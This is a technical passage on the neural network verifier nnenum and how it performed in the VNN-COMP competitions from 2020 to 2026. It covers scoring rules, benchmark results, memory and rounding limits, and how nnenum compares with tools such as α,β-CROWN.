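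The comparison also favored nnenum because its exact mode could specialize in fully connected ReLU networks, while several of the other tools supported more layer types and activation functions. Bak and colleagues argue that this class of networks is important enough to make the results meaningful. They also expected the field to adopt a standard input format and shared benchmarks as it matured, as other areas of formal verification had done.

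## How did nnenum do in the first two VNN-COMPs?

The first VNN-COMP was held in July 2020, at the conference where Bak and colleagues presented their paper, and provided some of the shared benchmarks they had expected the field to adopt. By Bak's account, nnenum was the only tool that verified every ACAS Xu instance. A year later, when all the tools ran on hardware of equal cost, nnenum came first on ACAS Xu and eighth overall.

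### 2020: every team on its own machine

The 2020 event had no winner. According to the workshop's page, VNN20 (2020), Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu organized it, and its main purpose was to agree on common problems before ranking anyone. Bak's slides list 18 teams that had intended to take part. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that eight did. The five benchmarks were ACAS Xu, three sets of classifiers for MNIST images of handwritten digits, and one set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

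Each team ran its own tool and reported its own times. The machines they used had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so Brix and colleagues say the results cannot be compared.

The 2020 ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, and six tools submitted results. The code's page, *nnenum*, describes nnenum as the only tool that verified every instance, each in under ten seconds. The abstract of the 2021 paper *nnenum* adds that it outperformed all the other tools there, "sometimes by orders of magnitude". Both descriptions are Bak's own, and they are harder to check than the 2021 results because the review by Brix and colleagues gives no results by tool for 2020, and VNN-COMP's website lists the organizers' 2020 report as available only on Overleaf, an online document editor. Later results make the speed believable, but they can't confirm that every other tool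 missed at least one instance.

Hardware may account for part of the margin. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) report in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that nnenum ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark on a 40-core Amazon server, at the top of the hardware range for that year. If Bak used the same server for ACAS Xu, a rival with four equally fast cores could have been up to ten times slower for that reason alone, which would not fully explain a hundredfold gap.

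For CIFAR-10 there are figures for three of the tools. The question for each photograph was whether the network would keep its answer if every color value changed by up to 2/255 of the full range (for one network) or 8/255 (for the other). The time limit was five minutes. De Palma and colleagues give timeouts as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of photographs:

| Tool | Processor | Timeouts at 2/255, of 82 | Timeouts at 8/255, of 56 |
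|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 8 cores, 3.6 GHz | 19 | 19 |
| nnenum | 40 cores, 2.4 GHz | 24 | 22 |
| ERAN | 10 cores | 23 | 23 |

VeriNet, Imperial College London's successor to Neurify, solved the most photographs with the fewest cores. nnenum and ERAN each left 46 photographs unsolved in total. Still, De Palma and colleagues, who were developing a rival tool, call nnenum and VeriNet the two best performers in the competition. This supports the statement on nnenum's code page that it was one of the best on CIFAR-10.

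The same page puts nnenum among the best on MNIST. SAIL, the Imperial College group that developed VeriNet and Venus, describes both verifiers as among the top performers on several benchmarks. There was no ranking, so several teams could correctly make such claims.

### The rules of 2021

For the second competition, the organizers ran all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines that cost about three dollars an hour. Each team chose one of two types. One had 48 virtual processors and 384 gigabytes of memory, and the other had eight virtual processors, 61 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many simple calculations at once. nnenum doesn't use a GPU, so it ran on the machine with 48 processors.

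*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* sets out the scoring for each instance:

- A correct verdict earned 10 points. If the property failed and random tests or a simple attack could already find a violation, it earned only 1.
- A wrong verdict cost 100 points.
- The fastest tool received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1.
- Times below one second counted as exactly one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal.

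Before comparing times, the organizers subtracted each tool's start-up time, which they estimated as its shortest run on any instance, including some trivial networks. Start-up took 1.0 second for nnenum and 6.1 seconds for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on a GPU. The correction mostly helped nnenum's rivals, since only one of the 12 competing tools, Marabou, started faster, in 0.2 seconds.

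A tool's score on a whole benchmark was a percentage of the best tool's points:

$$\text{benchmark score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{the tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points}}.$$

The overall score was the sum of these percentages over eight benchmarks; a ninth, cifar2020, didn't count. A tool got zero for a benchmark if it skipped it or finished with negative points. This floor at zero considerably reduced the penalty for wrong answers. Debona, for instance, finished with −722 points on a benchmark of database networks but lost only its score on that benchmark.

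No benchmark could take longer than six hours in total. Divided among 186 instances, that left 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question.

### How speed decided ACAS Xu

The organizers published a log entry for property 2 on network 4-2, the safe instance with 484,555 paths. Five tools finished it in time:

| Tool | Time after correction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 6.4 s | 12 |
| Venus | 10.5 s | 11 |
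| VeriNet | 41.1 s | 10 |
| OVAL | 62.5 s | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN | 64.8 s | 10 |

nnenum was about ten times as fast as OVAL (a GPU tool from Oxford) and α,β-CROWN, and this earned it two more points than they got. It would have earned the same two points for beating them by a third of a second. The bonus records who came first and ignores by how much.

The log also includes a rare run of the combined method on an instance with known exact times. nnenum's exact mode had taken about 15 seconds on this instance with 48 physical cores. In the competition, the version that also approximates took 7.4 seconds before the correction. The machines differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approximation saved time even on a property that leaves little room for error.

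The leading tools' results over the whole benchmark are below. The report gives each tool's verdicts, the number of times it was fastest and its total score. The split between verdict points and bonus points is calculated from those figures.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Times fastest | Verdict points | Speed bonus | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 138 | 47 | 155 | 1,598 | 312 | 1,910 | 100.0% |
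| VeriNet | 138 | 47 | 117 | 1,598 | 254 | 1,852 | 97.0% |
| Marabou | 137 | 46 | 115 | 1,578 | 231 | 1,809 | 94.7% |
| OVAL | 138 | 47 | 98 | 1,598 | 196 | 1,794 | 93.9% |
| Venus | 138 | 46 | 94 | 1,588 | 190 | 1,778 | 93.1% |
| α,β-CROWN | 138 | 47 | 67 | 1,598 | 134 | 1,732 | 90.7% |
| ERAN | 125 | 46 | 24 | 1,458 | 48 | 1,506 | 78.8% |

Here is the calculation for nnenum. A random tester that the organizers ran as a baseline found 28 of the violations, so those were worth one point each. The other 19 were worth ten, and so was each of the 138 proofs:

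$$138 \times 10 + 19 \times 10 + 28 \times 1 = 1{,}598.$$

Being fastest 155 times adds 310 points, and two second places bring the total to exactly 1,910.

Without the speed bonus, nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN would have shared first place. Venus missed one violation, and Marabou missed one violation and one proof. If nnenum really was the only tool to solve everything in 2020, its rivals caught up within a year, and it then led only in speed.

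That lead was often small. The "times fastest" counts for all the tools add up to 759 on 186 instances, so on average about four tools shared first place on each instance. Most of these ties probably came from the rule about times below one second. Instances solved that quickly don't distinguish the tools, so the ranking depended on the slower instances, where nnenum did well. The top three tools in the table all ran without a GPU, although GPU tools generally did better in the overall competition. Perhaps a network with 300 neurons is too small to benefit much from a GPU.

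By the verdicts known from 2020, 139 of the 186 instances are safe and 47 are unsafe. nnenum therefore appears to have found every violation, including the one for property 7, which had taken its exact mode 99 minutes. But no tool was credited with more than 138 proofs, one fewer than the number of safe instances. nnenum is unlikely to have run out of time on the last one, since it could verify every instance in under ten seconds in 2020 and now had 116 seconds and 48 processors. The organizers may have left that instance out because the tools disagreed about it, or the new standard file format for properties may have caused trouble, but the published totals don't show which.

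ACAS Xu also suited nnenum because its questions were known in advance. The organizers encouraged the teams that proposed benchmarks to generate new random instances for the final run, but the ACAS Xu questions were still the originals from 2017. The rules also let every team tune its tool for each benchmark, so the concern about overfitting to these 45 networks applies to the 2021 result too.

### Image networks and eighth place

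nnenum entered three other benchmarks, all of them image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Proved by nnenum | Falsified by nnenum | Most instances solved by any tool | nnenum's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnistfc | 35 | 12 | 70 | 66.3% |
| cifar2020 (unscored) | 62 | 13 | 190 | 33.5% |
| oval21 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 18.3% |

The mnistfc benchmark had 90 instances on three fully connected digit classifiers, which SAIL had first contributed in 2020. The classifiers have 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons. nnenum came eighth of the ten tools with a score there. It proved 35 instances safe, one more than ERAN and four fewer than VeriNet, but it found only 12 violations, compared with 22 for ERAN and 21 for VeriNet. The difference in violations accounts for nine of the 13 instances by which nnenum trailed VeriNet, and for its whole gap to ERAN in solved instances.

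nnenum had the same weakness on cifar2020, where it found 13 violations and each of the four leading tools found more than 40. The entry descriptions for VeriNet, OVAL and ERAN all include a gradient-based search for counterexamples. nnenum's doesn't, although the code's page lists attacks from foolbox as an option. If Bak left these attacks off, or if they had little time to run, nnenum would have had to find violations by splitting, which is slow when thousands of color values in an image can change.

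The cifar2020 result is also lower than one would expect from the year before. The benchmark contained both of the CIFAR-10 networks from 2020, with the same permitted changes and the same five-minute limit, plus a larger third network. On the two old networks alone, nnenum had finished 92 of 138 instances in 2020. In 2021 it finished 75 on all three. A different choice of photographs could explain part of the drop, and so could new settings or the switch to standard file formats. Whatever the cause, nnenum moved against the trend, since *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* reports significant progress by the tools on this benchmark and on ACAS Xu. (The organizers add that better hardware may be responsible for some of that progress.)

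The oval21 benchmark was hard for every tool. For each of its 30 instances, the OVAL team chose an input change too large for simple bounds to prove the network safe but too small for a standard attack to break it. The networks have between 3,172 and 6,756 neurons. With a limit of 12 minutes per instance, nnenum solved three and OVAL, which came first, solved 14. NNV was credited with 16, but penalties for wrong answers left its score below zero.

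With cifar2020 left out, nnenum's overall score was

$$100.0 + 66.3 + 18.3 = 184.6.$$

nnenum placed eighth of 12 teams. α,β-CROWN won with 779.7 points out of 800, ahead of VeriNet with 705.0. Debona, with 201.9, and Venus, with 189.2, finished just above nnenum.

Summing percentages favors tools that enter every benchmark, as Brix and colleagues acknowledge. nnenum could earn points on only three of the eight scored benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and ERAN entered all eight. But the missing entries explain only part of nnenum's rank. Averaging each tool's score over the scored benchmarks it entered would give nnenum 61.5% and move it up to sixth, just behind Venus with 63.1%. α,β-CROWN would still be far ahead with 97.5%.

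### Wrong answers, and an organizer with a tool in the race

The report lists no mismatched answers for nnenum, where a mismatch is an answer scored as wrong because it disagreed with those of other tools. Marabou had 26, Debona 14, NNV 12, NV.jl (a collection of verification algorithms in the Julia language) 5, and Venus 1. Each mismatch carried a penalty of 100 points, enough to cancel ten correct answers.

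A clean record like this is encouraging but doesn't prove correctness. Tools didn't yet have to supply a counterexample when they reported a violation, so when they disagreed, the organizers often couldn't check directly which tool was right. They considered two rules. Under "voting", the majority verdict counted as correct. Under "odd one out", a verdict counted as wrong only if one tool disagreed with all the others. Either rule can penalize a tool that is right when the rest are wrong, and neither can detect an error that all the tools share. The 2022 competition replaced the vote with a requirement to produce the counterexample.

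The 2021 competition also involved a conflict of interest. Bak organized it with Liu and Johnson, so he was among those responsible for measuring and scoring a field that included his own tool. Johnson was in a similar position, as a member of the NNV team and a coauthor of the 2020 paper on path enumeration. VNN20 names two organizers for the 2020 competition, and Bak isn't one of them.

The public repository for VNN-COMP 2021, *vnncomp2021 results*, contains every tool's verdict and raw time on every instance, along with the program that computes the scores. Anyone can change the rule for disagreements or the treatment of start-up time and recompute the scores. The competition report also gives the exact code version for most tools, including nnenum. Since nnenum needs no commercial license, anyone can rent the same type of machine for a few dollars an hour and repeat its part of the competition.

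The organizers changed the scoring after they had presented the results. ERAN's developers had shortened its start-up time on benchmarks that don't use the GPU, but the original method subtracted this shorter time on every benchmark, which made ERAN look slower on those that do. Measuring the two modes separately raised ERAN's overall score from 581.1 to 643.4. The organizers also removed the mnistfc results of RPM, a tool from Stanford, after a bug was found in how it read the property files. nnenum's score rose from 184.5 to 184.6, and it stayed in eighth place.

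It is impossible to tell from the files whether Bak's role gave him an advantage, such as more chances to try nnenum on the competition machines. In 2021, getting a tool to install often took several rounds of messages between its developers and the organizers, and Bak was both a developer and an organizer. Such an advantage would matter most for a narrow win. On ACAS Xu, nnenum finished 58 points ahead of VeriNet, all from the speed bonus, so the order of the top two is more sensitive to the details of measurement than the verdicts are.

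## On which networks has nnenum stayed competitive, and what limits it?

nnenum has entered every VNN-COMP so far. Since 2022 it has run each time on a rented machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. α,β-CROWN won all five of these competitions, and nnenum placed as follows:

| Year | nnenum's place | Tools ranked | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 11 | MN-BaB |
| 2023 | 5 | 7 | Marabou |
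| 2024 | 4 | 8 | PyRAT |
| 2025 | 6 | 7 | NeuralSAT |
| 2026 | 11 | 13 | vibecheck |

The number of tools and benchmarks kept changing, so nnenum's rankings are hard to compare. Its average score on the scored benchmarks it entered is a better guide. A score of 100 means matching the best tool. The totals in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), give an average of 59 over nine benchmarks. The totals in Kaulen and colleagues give 67 over 11 benchmarks for 2025, and those in Ladner and colleagues give 38 over 13 benchmarks for 2026.

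Improvements in other tools don't explain the whole drop. nnenum solved 1,596 instances in 2025 but only 1,378 in 2026, even though the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The 2026 version, from a partly new team, may have been worse than the previous one.

The competition reports describe few changes to the tool over these years. In 2022 Bak added code that turns max-pooling layers into ReLU layers. (Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block.) The conversion rests on the identity

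$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b),$$

and it let nnenum analyze VGG-16, a large and well-known image classifier. In 2023 came the single lower and upper bounds per neuron and the option to use Gurobi. The nnenum entry in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, repeats the 2023 description and lists the same additions as new. In 2026 the team reduced the memory that convolution layers need and added some support for residual connections, which let a value skip over layers.

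### Small networks, or few inputs that vary

nnenum's scores depend heavily on the type of network. The table gives them for 2022 and 2026, with a dash where the competition didn't include the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Size of network | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 neurons | 100 (unscored) | 90.3 |
| reach-prob-density | 4 to 8 | 128 to 512 neurons | 100 | – |
| rl-benchmarks | Not stated | 129 to 512 neurons | 98.7 | – |
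| collins-rul-cnn | 400 to 800, mostly fixed | 60,000 to 262,000 weights | 100 | 100 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 203,000 weights | – | 100 |
| vggnet16 | 150,528, some or all varying | 138 million weights | 72.2 | None solved |
| mnist-fc | 784 | 512 to 1,536 neurons | 67.4 | – |
| tllverifybench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million weights | 62.5 | 43.8 |
| metaroom | 5,376 | 466,000 to 7.4 million weights | – | 52.5 |
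| cora | 784 or 3,072 | 7 layers of 250 neurons | – | 14.5 |
| oval21 | 3,072 | 3,172 to 6,756 neurons | 13.7 | – |

nnenum does best on small networks and on networks where few inputs vary. The Collins benchmark shows that the varying inputs matter more than the total. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last from 400 to 800 sensor readings, but the robustness properties change only 2 to 16 of them.

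A score of 100 is also less distinctive than it used to be. In 2022 nnenum solved the most instances of the Collins benchmark, with 61, and the next two tools solved 60 each. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62, and nine solved every instance of linearizenn, a benchmark proposed by Bak's own group.

The low scores on image networks have two causes: nnenum proves fewer instances safe than the leading tools, and it finds fewer violations. On the cora benchmark in 2026, it proved 21 instances safe, compared with 25 for the leaders, but found only one violation, compared with 127. On mnist-fc in 2022, it found 11 violations and the leaders found 18. Its weakness at finding violations also cost it points in 2021.

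Konstantin Kaulen, one of the 2026 organizers, wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without any splitting. On the same type of machine as nnenum, it finished ninth, two places higher. On cora, it proved exactly as many instances as nnenum and found 126 violations. A good attack at the start of each run would probably have gained nnenum more points on cora than any improvement to its proofs.

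### ACAS Xu after nnenum's lead

In 2022 nnenum was the only tool to solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and it was the fastest on 174 of them, including ties. α,β-CROWN missed one violation. But the organizers didn't count the benchmark toward the total that year, and from 2023 on they gave no bonus for speed, which had been nnenum's main advantage.

By 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances: α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT, a zonotope-based verifier from the French research institute CEA-List. nnenum solved 183, as many as NeuralSAT and one fewer than CORA, but a penalty for one answer scored as incorrect put nnenum in eighth place. It still proved all 139 safe instances. One of the violations it failed to find was of property 7, which took nnenum's exact mode 99 minutes in 2020. α,β-CROWN found a violation of that property in 0.4 seconds.

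The report also lists the time of every tool on every instance. The times below are in seconds, after subtracting start-up time. (The report only numbers the instances. The property and network names assume that the numbers follow the usual order, which agrees with the known verdicts.)

| Instance | nnenum | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 1-1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
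| Property 1, network 5-8 | 61.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Property 2, network 4-2 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 25.4 | 8.1 |
| Property 3, network 3-2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Property 9, network 3-3 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

nnenum is still quick on the small input sets of properties 3 and 4, where it usually takes a fraction of a second. On property 2 with network 4-2, the instance with 484,555 paths, the order has reversed. In 2021 nnenum took 6.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 64.8. Five years later α,β-CROWN was about 17 times as fast as nnenum.

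This is partly due to progress by α,β-CROWN. In 2024 its developers improved how it splits the input box, and in 2025 they added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on what remains. Clip-and-Verify seems much like nnenum's domain contraction, applied to many subproblems at once on a GPU.

But nnenum also became ten times slower on this instance, even though it ran on a machine with more processors than in 2021. The network and the property are the same, so the method can't be the cause. The most likely cause is a change in the code or its settings.

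### Why more pixels mean more paths

A short calculation shows how the number of undecided neurons depends on the input set. Take a neuron in the first layer with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, and let $z$ be the value it receives at the center of the input box. If every input may change by up to $\delta$, the neuron's input ranges over

$$z \pm \delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i|,$$

and its sign is undecided exactly when $|z| < \delta \sum_i |w_i|$. The sum includes only inputs that may vary. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and $\delta$ is also 0.05, then 784 varying pixels can move the neuron's input by almost 2 in either direction, but 16 varying inputs can move it by only 0.04. A neuron with $z = 0.5$ is undecided in the first case and on in the second.

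The four-neuron network shows the effect on paths. Put a square box around the input $(0.75, 1)$ and let both inputs change by up to $\delta$:

| $\delta$ | Paths |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.125 to 0.375 | 2 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.875 | 4 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 5 |
| Above 1 | 6 |

If only $x_1$ may change, a $\delta$ of 0.6 gives two paths instead of four. The number of paths never exceeds six because this network has only three switching boundaries, two of them parallel. A network with hundreds of undecided neurons and at least as many varying inputs has no comparably low limit.

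A network with few inputs can still have many paths, though. The networks in tllverifybench have two inputs, but nnenum proved only 3 of the 20 safe instances in 2026. With two inputs, a single layer of 1,000 neurons can cut the plane into 500,501 regions, and later layers cut those regions further. FastBATLLNN, a specialized program that also enumerates regions, solved all 32 instances in 2022. It uses the special structure of these networks to keep the work polynomial in the number of neurons. So enumeration can succeed on this benchmark, but not if the program treats the network as an arbitrary chain of ReLU layers.

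The sat-relu benchmark is designed to be hard. Edoardo Manino encoded random logic formulas as networks with one hidden layer, following the construction that Katz and colleagues used to argue that verification is NP-complete. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and part of the network checks that it is either 0 or 1. With up to 100 variables, those checks alone can produce a huge number of sign patterns. In 2026, nnenum found 28 of the 50 violations but proved only 3 of the 50 safe instances, while four other tools solved all 100 instances.

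Another benchmark, relusplitter, makes existing problems harder without changing what the network computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program that rewrites a network so that neurons with a fixed sign become undecided. One identity that can do this is

$$x = t + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - x).$$

The right-hand side equals $x$ everywhere, but both of its neurons switch at $x = t$. Exact enumeration would split the set there and repeat the remaining work for each part, even though the network computes the same affine function on both. The nnenum team entered this benchmark in 2026, but the tool is missing from the results, which by the report's convention means it timed out on every instance. This is surprising because some of the source problems come from ACAS Xu, so a technical fault may have contributed.

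### The memory needed for VGG-16

On a very large network, nnenum can run out of memory before the number of paths becomes a problem. A star set or zonotope needs one generator for each input that varies, and each generator stores one number for every value in the current layer. The size of the generator matrix therefore grows with the number of varying inputs times the number of values in the layer.

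VGG-16 takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 input values. Its first layer applies 64 filters at every pixel and produces $224 \times 224 \times 64 = 3{,}211{,}264$ values. If every color value may change, and each number takes four bytes, the matrix needs

$$150{,}528 \times 3{,}211{,}264 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.9 \text{ terabytes}.$$

The machine that nnenum used in 2026 has 256 gigabytes, so this single matrix is more than seven times too big for it.

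The size is proportional to the number of inputs that vary. One generator at this layer takes about 13 megabytes, so the machine could hold almost 20,000 of them if it stored nothing else. That explains how nnenum could do well on VGG-16 in 2022, when the properties ranged from a change to a single pixel to changes in more than 95,000 input values. nnenum solved 12 instances and came second to α,β-CROWN, which solved 15. The next two tools solved six each.

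Most entries of the matrix are zero at first, so storing only the nonzero ones could get around the limit. VGG-16's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, so one input value affects at most $9 \times 64 = 576$ of the 3.2 million values in the first layer. The nonzero entries would take less than a gigabyte, plus the space for their positions. The 2026 team presumably had this in mind when it improved the handling of "sparse" transformations. The benefit fades with depth, because each input value affects up to 1,600 values after a second such layer, and the affected area keeps growing.

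Approximation makes the matrix larger again, because each approximated neuron adds a generator. If 1% of the neurons in the first layer are undecided, approximating them adds 32,000 generators. Max pooling adds undecided neurons too. VGG-16's first pooling layer takes the largest of four values at 802,816 places, and each place needs three comparisons by the identity above, so the converted network has 2.4 million additional neurons that may switch.

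The 2026 version of the benchmark includes changes to all 150,528 input values. nnenum appears to have solved none of the 18 instances in this version, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Methods such as CROWN can work backward from the output, carrying one linear formula for each quantity being bounded rather than one column for each pixel. They can process these formulas in batches that fit in memory.

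### Curved activations and GPUs

Splitting works because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A sigmoid, which maps any number smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, is curved everywhere. Each piece is still curved no matter how many times the program splits the input range, so exact analysis never finishes. Vision transformers and the power-grid networks in ml4acopf contain curved functions like this, so nnenum can't handle them without a new kind of approximation.

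This is one reason nnenum took part in only 13 of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026. Other reasons include network size and unsupported layers. Even a perfect result on those 13 would have earned it 1,300 points and fifth place, far behind α,β-CROWN's 2,344 points.

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both conclude that the best tools compute linear bounds on a GPU and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Computing these bounds is mostly large matrix multiplication, and a GPU can process thousands of subproblems together. nnenum relies on the simplex method, in which each step depends on the result of the last. Running it on millions of small linear programs (LPs) that each take a different number of steps makes it much harder to keep a GPU busy.

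Still, hardware can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum took second, third and fourth place, all without a GPU, and three tools on GPU machines finished in the last three places. NNV, nnenum's older relative, came fifth in 2026 although it ran nearly everything on the processor. It too uses star sets, but it starts by searching for counterexamples and then tries increasingly precise analyses. It scored 97 on metaroom and 68 on cora, compared with nnenum's 53 and 15. (One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so not every "safe" verdict from it need be a proof.)

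### Rounding errors and the 58 penalties

Because nnenum solves its LPs in floating point without rounding its bounds outward, a rounding error could in principle produce a wrong verdict.

One small error does little harm. Suppose a neuron's true lower bound is $-10^{-9}$ and the solver returns 0. The program then treats the neuron as on and passes along values as low as $-10^{-9}$ where the neuron would output 0. Later layers can magnify the difference, but it would normally lead to a wrong "safe" verdict only if an output came extremely close to the unsafe set.

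A solver can also fail more seriously, as in a case involving Marabou and Gurobi that Brix and colleagues reported in 2023. On networks with vision-transformer layers, Gurobi could report that no violation existed where the α,β-CROWN team expected one. Those problems were more complicated than nnenum's LPs, but nnenum depends on its solver in the same way. If the solver wrongly reports that a set doesn't reach the unsafe outputs, no later step in the program will detect the error.

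nnenum had no incorrect results in 2022 or 2025. In 2026 it had 58. Of these, 54 were on safenlp, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, two were on malbeware, and ACAS Xu and cersyve had one each. Each cost 150 points, the equivalent of 15 correct answers. On safenlp, nnenum solved 841 of the 1,080 instances, and the penalties reduced its score from 77.9 to 2.9. (Its place didn't depend on them. Without any penalties its total would have risen from 489 to about 617, still below the 650 of the tool in tenth place.)

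The report counts wrong verdicts and unacceptable counterexamples together, so the total doesn't show which kind these were. The difference matters because a wrong "safe" verdict would mean nnenum had missed a violation, while a rejected counterexample might be a real violation that was off by a rounding error.

The second explanation is more likely for most of them, because the rules changed in 2026. The organizers began checking every counterexample against the input limits with no tolerance. They allowed a deviation of up to $10^{-4}$ in the outputs, but a counterexample that needed this allowance couldn't be used to prove another tool wrong.

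The four-neuron network shows how strict this is. Let outputs with $y_2 \ge 1$ be unsafe. An LP solver usually returns a corner, and one corner of the bad region is $(0.5, 1.91421\ldots)$, where $y_2$ is exactly 1. Rounding this input to four decimals gives $(0.5, 1.9142)$, where $y_2 \approx 0.99999$. That output misses the unsafe set by less than the allowance, so the counterexample would earn full points. If the solver instead returned $(1, 2.0000001)$, the output would be clearly unsafe, but the input would lie outside the box by one part in 20 million. Under the 2026 rules, that counterexample would be incorrect and incur a 150-point penalty.

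safenlp invites this problem. Its input sets are boxes with 30 dimensions, and at a corner of such a box every input sits exactly on one of its limits, so there are 30 chances for rounding to go the wrong way.

NeuralSAT's results also point to the new rule as the probable cause. Its incorrect results rose from 5 in 2025 to 94 in 2026, and 86 of the 94 were on safenlp. Its entries for both years list the same version of the code, so if that listing is right, the code can't explain the increase. The organizers have published every tool's results, so anyone can look up what nnenum answered in the 54 cases. Until someone does, it remains possible that nnenum wrongly answered "safe" in some of them, particularly because its 2026 version also contained new code.

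The only ACAS Xu penalty was on property 2 with network 1-5, where seven other tools found a violation. This also fits either explanation.

sat-relu provides a cleaner test, because its author knows the right answer to every instance in advance. nnenum answered 31 of the 100 in 2026 and got none wrong, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. By contrast, the vision-transformer benchmark excludes instances where an attack finds a violation, so a tool that wrongly answered "safe" there would probably go unpunished. A clean record means more on benchmarks with many known violations, such as ACAS Xu.

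Users who need protection from rounding errors can choose PyRAT, which its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. It had no incorrect results in 2026. The organizers eventually want to require proofs of "safe" verdicts that a separate program could check.

### What nnenum adds to other tools

A tool that loses overall may still be worth running if it solves instances that the others can't. One way to measure this is the tool's marginal contribution. Let $v(S)$ be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set $S$ solves. The marginal contribution of tool $i$ is the decrease in $v$ from removing $i$ from the full set of tools.

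This measure can be harsh. If two tools solve exactly the same instances, both have a marginal contribution of zero, even if no other tool solves anything. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the $n$ tools in the full set $N$ join one at a time in every possible order. It averages what tool $i$ adds at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

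The ACAS Xu results for nnenum and α,β-CROWN show how the two measures differ:

| Year | Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | nnenum | 186 | 1 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | 185 | 0 | 92.5 |
| 2026 | nnenum | 183 | 0 | 91.5 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 186 | 3 | 94.5 |

nnenum's Shapley value in 2026 is the average of 183 (if it joins first) and 0 (if it joins second). nnenum and α,β-CROWN remain close by this measure, but someone who already runs α,β-CROWN gains no verdicts from adding nnenum.

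The same is true of most other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN alone solved every instance of nine of the 12 benchmarks where nnenum appears in the 2026 results. nnenum could have added a verdict only on the other three: cgan, cora and metaroom.

nnenum had the shortest start-up time of all 13 tools in 2026, at 0.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT. With start-up included, property 3 on network 3-2 takes about 1.9 seconds with nnenum and 7.1 with α,β-CROWN. nnenum may well still be the quickest choice for checking a single property of a small network, particularly on a computer without a GPU. It is also useful for checking α,β-CROWN's results, because it uses a different method and is less likely to have the same bugs.

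Path enumeration can also help check whether two networks are equivalent. The checker by Teuber and colleagues runs it on one network and then the other. The path counts can multiply, since every finished set from the first network may split again in the second. If one network is a slightly altered copy of the other, their boundaries nearly coincide, and many of the extra pieces will be thin slivers between those boundaries.

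The competition has started to include questions about several networks at once, which the file format introduced in 2026 can express. One of the new benchmarks, isomorphic-acasxu, seems from its name to compare versions of the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, and nnenum did not take part.

Hjort and Rezine's 2026 verifier borrows from path enumeration in another way. It can place its cuts along the boundary where a neuron switches, as nnenum does, and it reuses bounds from earlier steps, much as nnenum does with its eager bounds.

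Bak's group has built a second verifier, vibecheck, which was the runner-up in 2026. It still includes star sets and zonotopes but combines them with linear bounds, a mixed-integer solver and splitting on a GPU. Bak and Doug Wehbe, who also worked on that year's nnenum, created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The new verifier solved 3,108 instances, more than twice as many as nnenum, and had no incorrect results.
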